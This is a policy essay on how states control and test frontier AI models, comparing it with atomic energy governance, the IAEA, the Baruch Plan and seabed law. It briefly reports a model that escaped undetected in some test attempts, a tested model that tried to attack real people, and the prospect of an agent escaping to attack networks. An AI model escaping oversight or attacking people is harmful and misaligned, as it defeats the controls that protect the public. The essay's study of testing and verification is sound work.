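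A ban based on nationality also applies to foreign testers inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, a British tester could not have avoided the June order by flying to California. The order would also have covered foreign researchers at American testing organisations, as it did Anthropic's own foreign staff. Developers and testers would have to separate their safety teams by nationality and visa status, probably during an emergency.

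Governments that regard a model as a military asset tend to keep its test results secret. The tests in the June executive order, for example, are classified. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing hacking abilities in August. The White House had still not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help other attackers. But if the pass mark is secret too, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe.

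AISI has also not disclosed who made DERWENT, a model in its December results that escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts. Readers can learn from this result that the problem extends beyond Mythos 5.2, but they do not know which model to avoid.

The history of oil reserves gives some reason to doubt that a state can fairly evaluate an asset it claims to own. In the 1980s, when OPEC was considering reserves in setting members' production quotas, Kuwait raised its declared reserves by about 40 per cent and Saudi Arabia by about 50 per cent, without announcing discoveries on that scale. The new figures may still have been right. Buyers had to take the Saudi figure on trust for about thirty years, until Saudi Aramco published an outside audit in 2019. The auditors' estimate was slightly higher than the company's own.

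The US Commerce Department tests American AI models, decides who may export them and promotes their sale abroad. A 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the department's AI testing center, found that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The finding may well be correct, since anyone can download the model and check. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority, which gives foreign governments a reason to want a second opinion. A large public shareholding in American AI companies, like the half stake Bernie Sanders proposed, would also give the US government a financial motive to favor their models.

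### Models that nobody releases

Pre-release testing is planned around a launch date. If a developer uses its best model only inside the company, or only for its government, there is no such date, and outsiders may not know the model exists. Resource nationalism makes such restricted use more likely, because a state that wants an advantage over its rivals has little reason to let a developer sell them its strongest model.

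Such a model can still do harm, because it can help design its successor and thieves can steal it. AISI wrote in October that risks were emerging earlier, during development. It said it did not want to impose requirements on developers, so for now it aims to agree on good practice with them.

*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the US government use the Defense Production Act to survey frontier developers every quarter about their most capable models, including those in internal use. Washington would learn how capable the most advanced models are, but the law lets officials keep the answers confidential, so other governments might learn nothing. The survey would also miss dangerous abilities that developers had not looked for.

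### The case for state control

A state with more control over developers could also improve testing. AISI can only ask developers for a model. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A developer's home state is best placed to do this because the company, its staff and the weights are within its reach. It could order tests of internal models and give allied institutes access by licence.

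There is some evidence for this. The June order led Anthropic to promise officials earlier access and computing power for their tests. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Washington also has a fair reason to choose its testing partners carefully. In the July incident, a foreign government's laboratory was running an American model on the open internet with its filters off when the model tried to attack real people. AISI noticed data leaving its system and began investigating within minutes, but a cautious official might still want conditions on the next test.

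So far, though, American control has mainly given American officials more access, while allies' access has been decided case by case. Washington reportedly refused Britain an exemption in June, asked developers to keep models from AISI in September and relented in October. Excluding AISI probably also reduces the total amount of good testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

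A customer state can try to use access to its market as leverage. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. But if the EU required access that the United States had banned, the developer would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market. In practice the EU has negotiated access, which took months. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

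### Arrangements that could work

Institutes have had the most success sharing methods and results without moving the model. AISI has published its Inspect software for running evaluations and, in June 2026, more of the research tools behind its tests. In May, it agreed with Australia's institute to collaborate on methods and share findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety at the end of June. None of this requires an export licence for a model. However, an institute without access to the model has to trust someone else's result. Published tests also lose value if developers train on them, so institutes have to keep some questions private.

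Running the tests in the developer's country would solve part of the problem. Foreign testers could work in a secure room at the company, which would keep the weights and activations inside the country. The joint tests of 2024 are a loose precedent, since British and American testers examined the same models and compared what they found. Such visits would probably be enough under a ban on exporting weights, but under an order like June's the visitors would still need a licence. They could instead send their tests to CAISI for American staff to run, but good testers change their questions in response to the answers, which is slow to do through intermediaries.

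That leaves a licence exemption for named institutes. Commerce drew up a list of this kind in June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). No foreign institute is publicly known to have received an exemption. The United States set a precedent in defence trade in 2024, when it exempted Britain and Australia from many of its arms export licence requirements.

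In response to the June order, University of Surrey researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts. For testing, a useful guarantee would name the institute, cover its staff of any nationality, and specify whether they may remove safeguards, read the model's full reasoning and study its activations. It would also have to stay in force during an emergency order. The US government could still withdraw the guarantee, as it can any licence, but it would have to tell an allied government that it was doing so. In September, AISI's access depended on a private request from the White House to two companies.

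## Atomic energy and proposals for joint governance of AI

In 1946 the US Congress claimed atomic energy far more completely than any government has yet claimed AI. The Atomic Energy Act made the government the only lawful owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The United States loosened that claim over nearly twenty years, and several current proposals for joint governance of AI copy institutions from that period.

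### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any produced later. The commission also had to own every plant that made such material, apart from small research facilities. Private companies could still own uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it after mining.

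The Act also controlled knowledge, through a new category called "restricted data" that covered weapon design, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment it existed and stayed secret until the commission released it, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. An equivalent rule for AI would make the weights of any sufficiently capable model a state secret as soon as training finished.

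Congress could make this claim cheaply because the government had no private industry to buy out. It had spent about $2 billion on the wartime Manhattan Project and already owned the plants, which companies such as General Electric continued to run under contract. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, so a similar law today would cost far more.

### Britain builds its own bomb

British scientists helped persuade American officials in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and a British team later worked at Los Alamos. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. The agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know about it when they voted for the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act barred exchanges on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its rules on restricted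 data prevented the sharing of weapon designs.

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952 and had a working hydrogen bomb by the end of 1957. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to exchange weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the resulting defence agreement is still in force.

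The ban made Britain repeat expensive work but did not stop it from building a bomb. It may not even have caused the British programme, because some ministers wanted a national bomb for status. Britain regained access by building the weapon that American secrecy was supposed to keep from other countries. If Washington guaranteed access to frontier models only to allies with strong developers of their own, it would give its other allies a similar incentive to develop such models themselves.

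### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was writing the Act, American officials were proposing to give up the country's atomic monopoly. A report by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium and operate the dangerous plants. They doubted that inspectors could reliably tell whether a national plant was working for peace or war. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, inspectors could establish a violation by finding one that someone else ran.

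The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to verify compliance. Soviet officials objected to the American plan because it would remove their veto, put part of their economy under foreign control, and create an authority in which the United States could expect a friendly majority. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that they saw the plan as an unfair attempt to preserve American dominance. The Americans thought a ban without inspection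 would disarm only the countries that obeyed it.

The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it could not work without Soviet participation.

The plan would probably have failed whatever Congress did. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and had little reason to stop before he had a bomb. He got one in August 1949. It closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet agents in 1945, a year before Congress protected the design by law.

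### The reopening, 1953 to 1964

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let American companies own reactors under licence and let the government share civilian technology with countries that accepted conditions. The government still owned the fuel and leased it out. It set aside 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for research reactors abroad, and recipients had to accept American inspection. Government ownership of the fuel had blocked cooperation with other countries for eight years, but now it gave officials a convenient way to attach conditions to that cooperation.

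The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, with the Soviet Union as a founding member. Little uranium passed through the agency, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. But its inspectors gradually took over checks that the United States had been making. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, extended inspection to most of the world. States make their promises in the treaty, and the agency verifies them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the same division of labour for AI.

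The NPT is openly unequal, since it let five states keep their bombs, but nearly every country joined. The states without bombs got access to civilian technology, a promise of disarmament talks and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. Baruch had offered the Soviet Union much less of what it wanted.

Congress ended compulsory government ownership of nuclear fuel in 1964. Power companies could own their fuel, and after a transition period they were required to. The licences, inspections and export controls remained, and officials no longer needed to own uranium to control how people used it.

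### An atomic agency for AI

Current proposals for joint governance of AI make very different demands on a company that holds frontier weights.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agency on the atomic model | Declare its models, secure them and admit testers | The developer |
| International laboratory alongside private ones | Perhaps nothing, or supply a model | Both, for their own models |
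| International laboratory with a monopoly | Stop frontier development | The laboratory |
| Limits verified through computing power | Report its chips, accept monitors and stay below a limit | The developer |

OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and António Guterres, then UN secretary-general, supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revived the idea in May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. He suggested a US-led body that would include China and could start by connecting CAISI, the American testing centre, with other countries' AI institutes. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) notes that White House officials had earlier indicated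 they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

In July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum that would set standards, assess risks and reward countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" with access to AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This is close to Eisenhower's bargain. Cullen O'Keefe, who helped to write the Windfall Clause, had proposed a similar exchange called Chips for Peace, which he described to Lawfare as an adaptation of the American atomic deal. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them.

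The companies disagree on who should enforce the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release immediately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, with reviews that are voluntary at first. Altman's forum would depend on governments agreeing with one another, which is harder. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments and civil society should help write any standards that the companies propose. This is sensible because companies that help write the rules can tailor them to their own interests.

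By September OpenAI was asking for more than testing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop. Developers would then accept limits on which models they could make, as well as checks on finished models.

Customers would have reason to doubt any promise of supply. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel two Indian reactors at Tarapur for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress required foreign customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. India refused, the United States stopped deliveries, and France took over the supply in the early 1980s. A country that had joined Altman's forum and followed every rule could likewise lose access if Washington changed the rules or issued another order like that of June 2026.

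The IAEA's central method would also work badly for weights. Its inspectors check a plant's accounts against the material they find there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 90. It should have 510 left. If inspectors find only 502, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is about what the agency assumes a state would need for a first bomb. But someone who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so the accounts would still balance after a theft.

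Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium, which can reveal enrichment that took place years earlier. Copying a file leaves no such residue, so an AI agency could test the models that developers declared, but it could not use these methods to show that nobody had another copy.

### A jointly owned laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) applies Acheson and Lilienthal's idea to AI. It proposes a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and whose members would ban everyone else from doing so. Inspectors would have a simple rule to apply, because any frontier training run outside the consortium would be illegal. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors would have to stop developing advanced AI, which is their main work.

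Milder proposals would leave private developers in business. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a partnership that would build or buy frontier models and spread access to them, and a separate project for safety research. Spreading access could also spread dangerous capabilities. The safety project would make a more limited demand of companies, which would need to share their best models.

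People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that an international project would raise fewer doubts about legitimacy than a corporate or national one, especially if its members represented all regions. But CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. An AI laboratory that published dangerous weights would defeat much of its purpose.

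Joint uranium enrichment is probably a better comparison, because the partners have to keep the technology secret. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco, which still operates. Each extra partner and contractor gave spies another place to find the technology. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme.

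In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and lent it more than $1 billion. After the 1979 revolution the two sides disputed payments and deliveries, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. A small shareholder in an AI laboratory on another state's territory could end up in the same position.

If every member received a copy of the weights, they would be only as secure as the most careless member's copy. If the weights stayed in one place, the host could seize them or cut off the other members. The members could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves, so that no government could load the model alone, but the host would still control the building and the machines while the model was running.

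### Limits verified through computing power

Inspectors can count chips, unlike copies of a file. A few companies supply the parts and machines needed to make advanced chips, so governments could in principle track each new one from the factory to a registered data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends this tracking over relying on finding secret data centres later.

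Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals of this kind. They divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in known data centres, making sure new chips go only to such centres, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two feasible even if a dangerous model comes to need much less computing power. Finding hidden chips becomes impossible at some point, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

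The existing gap is large. Epoch AI located about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large data centres. It identified the owners of 15.7 million chips. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more than a research group using public sources.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a realistic 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips could reach the AI Diffusion Rule's training threshold in about ten months. A state could therefore train a model that meets the threshold at a site near the limit of reliable detection. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, a site one-eighth as large could train an equally capable model three years later.

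*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would go much further, requiring continuous monitoring of clusters with more computing power than about 16 H100 chips, which would fit in two or three servers. Monitors would measure electricity use, heat and network traffic, so they would not have to read the weights. But finding every undeclared cluster of that size would require informants and intelligence as well as satellites.

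*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of declared data centres as possible now, though it needs many inspectors, and the most thorough checks against deliberate deception are not yet practical. IAEA inspections were also vulnerable to deception. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency's inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings close to the ones they inspected.

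A chip agreement would also do little to control models that already exist. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and states could keep using and copying the models they had when they signed. This would favor the leading country, and Gromyko had made roughly the same complaint.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal did not include chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

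Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. Xi said that AI should always develop "under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). They agreed to set up the incident channel and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026).

Before the next summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They could do this without showing each other any weights. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

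Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Another meeting was due in Miami in mid-December.

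None of the announced commitments limits what either country may train or lets one inspect the other's data centres. They are closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than to the Baruch Plan. A warning channel could still help if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked networks in the other, because officials might otherwise mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

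The two governments also disagree about who should lead. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). OpenAI's proposals put the United States in charge. China might join a US-led body in return for benefits, as many countries joined the NPT, but Lehane and Altman have offered no detailed terms.

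### Does state control make agreement harder?

A state that regards its models as national assets may see inspection as giving up control of them. It may also hide its best work, since a rival can respond only to what it knows about. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that each government already tends to see the other's control over its developers as preparation for military use. If Washington leaves China out of every serious forum, Chinese officials will have more reason to see American safety rules as an attempt to contain China.

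The history of atomic negotiations gives this argument considerable support. In the test ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union offered three, and they never agreed on a number. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, but allowed them underground. An early AI agreement might similarly cover only very large data centres that satellites can see.

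AI may make the suspicion worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

The opposing argument is that only a state in control of its developers can make a binding promise. If the United States agreed to pause training above some limit, China would want to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic had to obey. In 1964 President Johnson and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, each announced cuts in the production of fissile material for weapons without needing a company's consent.

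However, a state can keep such promises without owning the asset. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a Utah factory owned by a private company, Hercules. The American government had promised to admit them and had the legal power to do so. In Europe, the 1957 Euratom treaty made civilian fissile material the formal property of a joint community, but it gave users an unlimited right to use and consume the material, and the formal ownership matters far less than the inspections.

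The history of atomic energy therefore supports state authority over developers, but it gives little reason to prefer state ownership. The United States has less authority over AI than it needs for a strong agreement, as the doubtful legal basis of the June export order showed. Congress could provide that authority with a licensing law like the one for nuclear plants. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, also sees national legislation as the foundation for an international framework.

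Private developers may make some promises easier to verify, because their customers, investors or foreign staff may notice a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten list whistleblower protection as one way to find hidden chips. A government that moved all frontier research into classified laboratories would control it more tightly, but its rivals would have less reason to believe what it told them.

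Verification can also improve with practice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. Washington and Moscow began inspecting medium-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. According to the study, governments could, with preparation, reduce the secrecy and cost problems of monitoring AI chips to levels that nuclear negotiators managed. However, governments had decades to learn how to verify limits on missiles, and they may not have that long with AI.

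### The seabed as common heritage

Governments have also tried declaring a resource the property of everyone. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed beyond national limits should be the "common heritage of mankind". Potato-sized nodules there contain nickel, cobalt and other metals. The General Assembly adopted the principle in 1970 by 108 votes to none, with the United States in favour and 14 countries abstaining.

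President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because of its rules on seabed mining. The convention created an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company. A private firm that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value and leave one for the authority to use or reserve for poorer countries. The firm might also have to sell its technology to the authority's company. The convention also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

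Most other industrial countries stayed out too. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory technology sales and the production limits, and most industrial countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention. Nobody mined the international seabed commercially in the next thirty years, so there were no profits to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a separate American law, and The Metals Company applied for one within days.

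Model weights fit the common heritage principle less well than seabed nodules, which occur naturally and lie outside every country's territory. Developers make weights inside the territory of states that can protect them. The training data fits the principle better, but the seabed negotiations suggest that demanding the technology itself would drive away the few countries that have it.

The idea of reserved sites is more promising. A developer could set aside part of its computing power for researchers and public services in poorer countries without giving anyone its weights. The developer could withdraw that access, so a treaty would need to guarantee it.

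The convention also requires some countries to share revenue from offshore oil and minerals while keeping their rights to them. The rule applies where a country's continental shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. After five years of production at a site beyond that limit, the country must pay the authority 1 per cent of the value of the site's production, for distribution to other countries. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7 per cent.

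For AI, the five free years would have to apply to the company rather than to each model, because a frontier model is out of date within months and nobody would ever pay. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year, the 7 per cent rate would raise $4.8 billion, or roughly 58 cents for each person in the world, while the Windfall Clause would raise nothing. But the company's home state would have to agree to the payments, and American opponents of the seabed convention have long objected to this rule.
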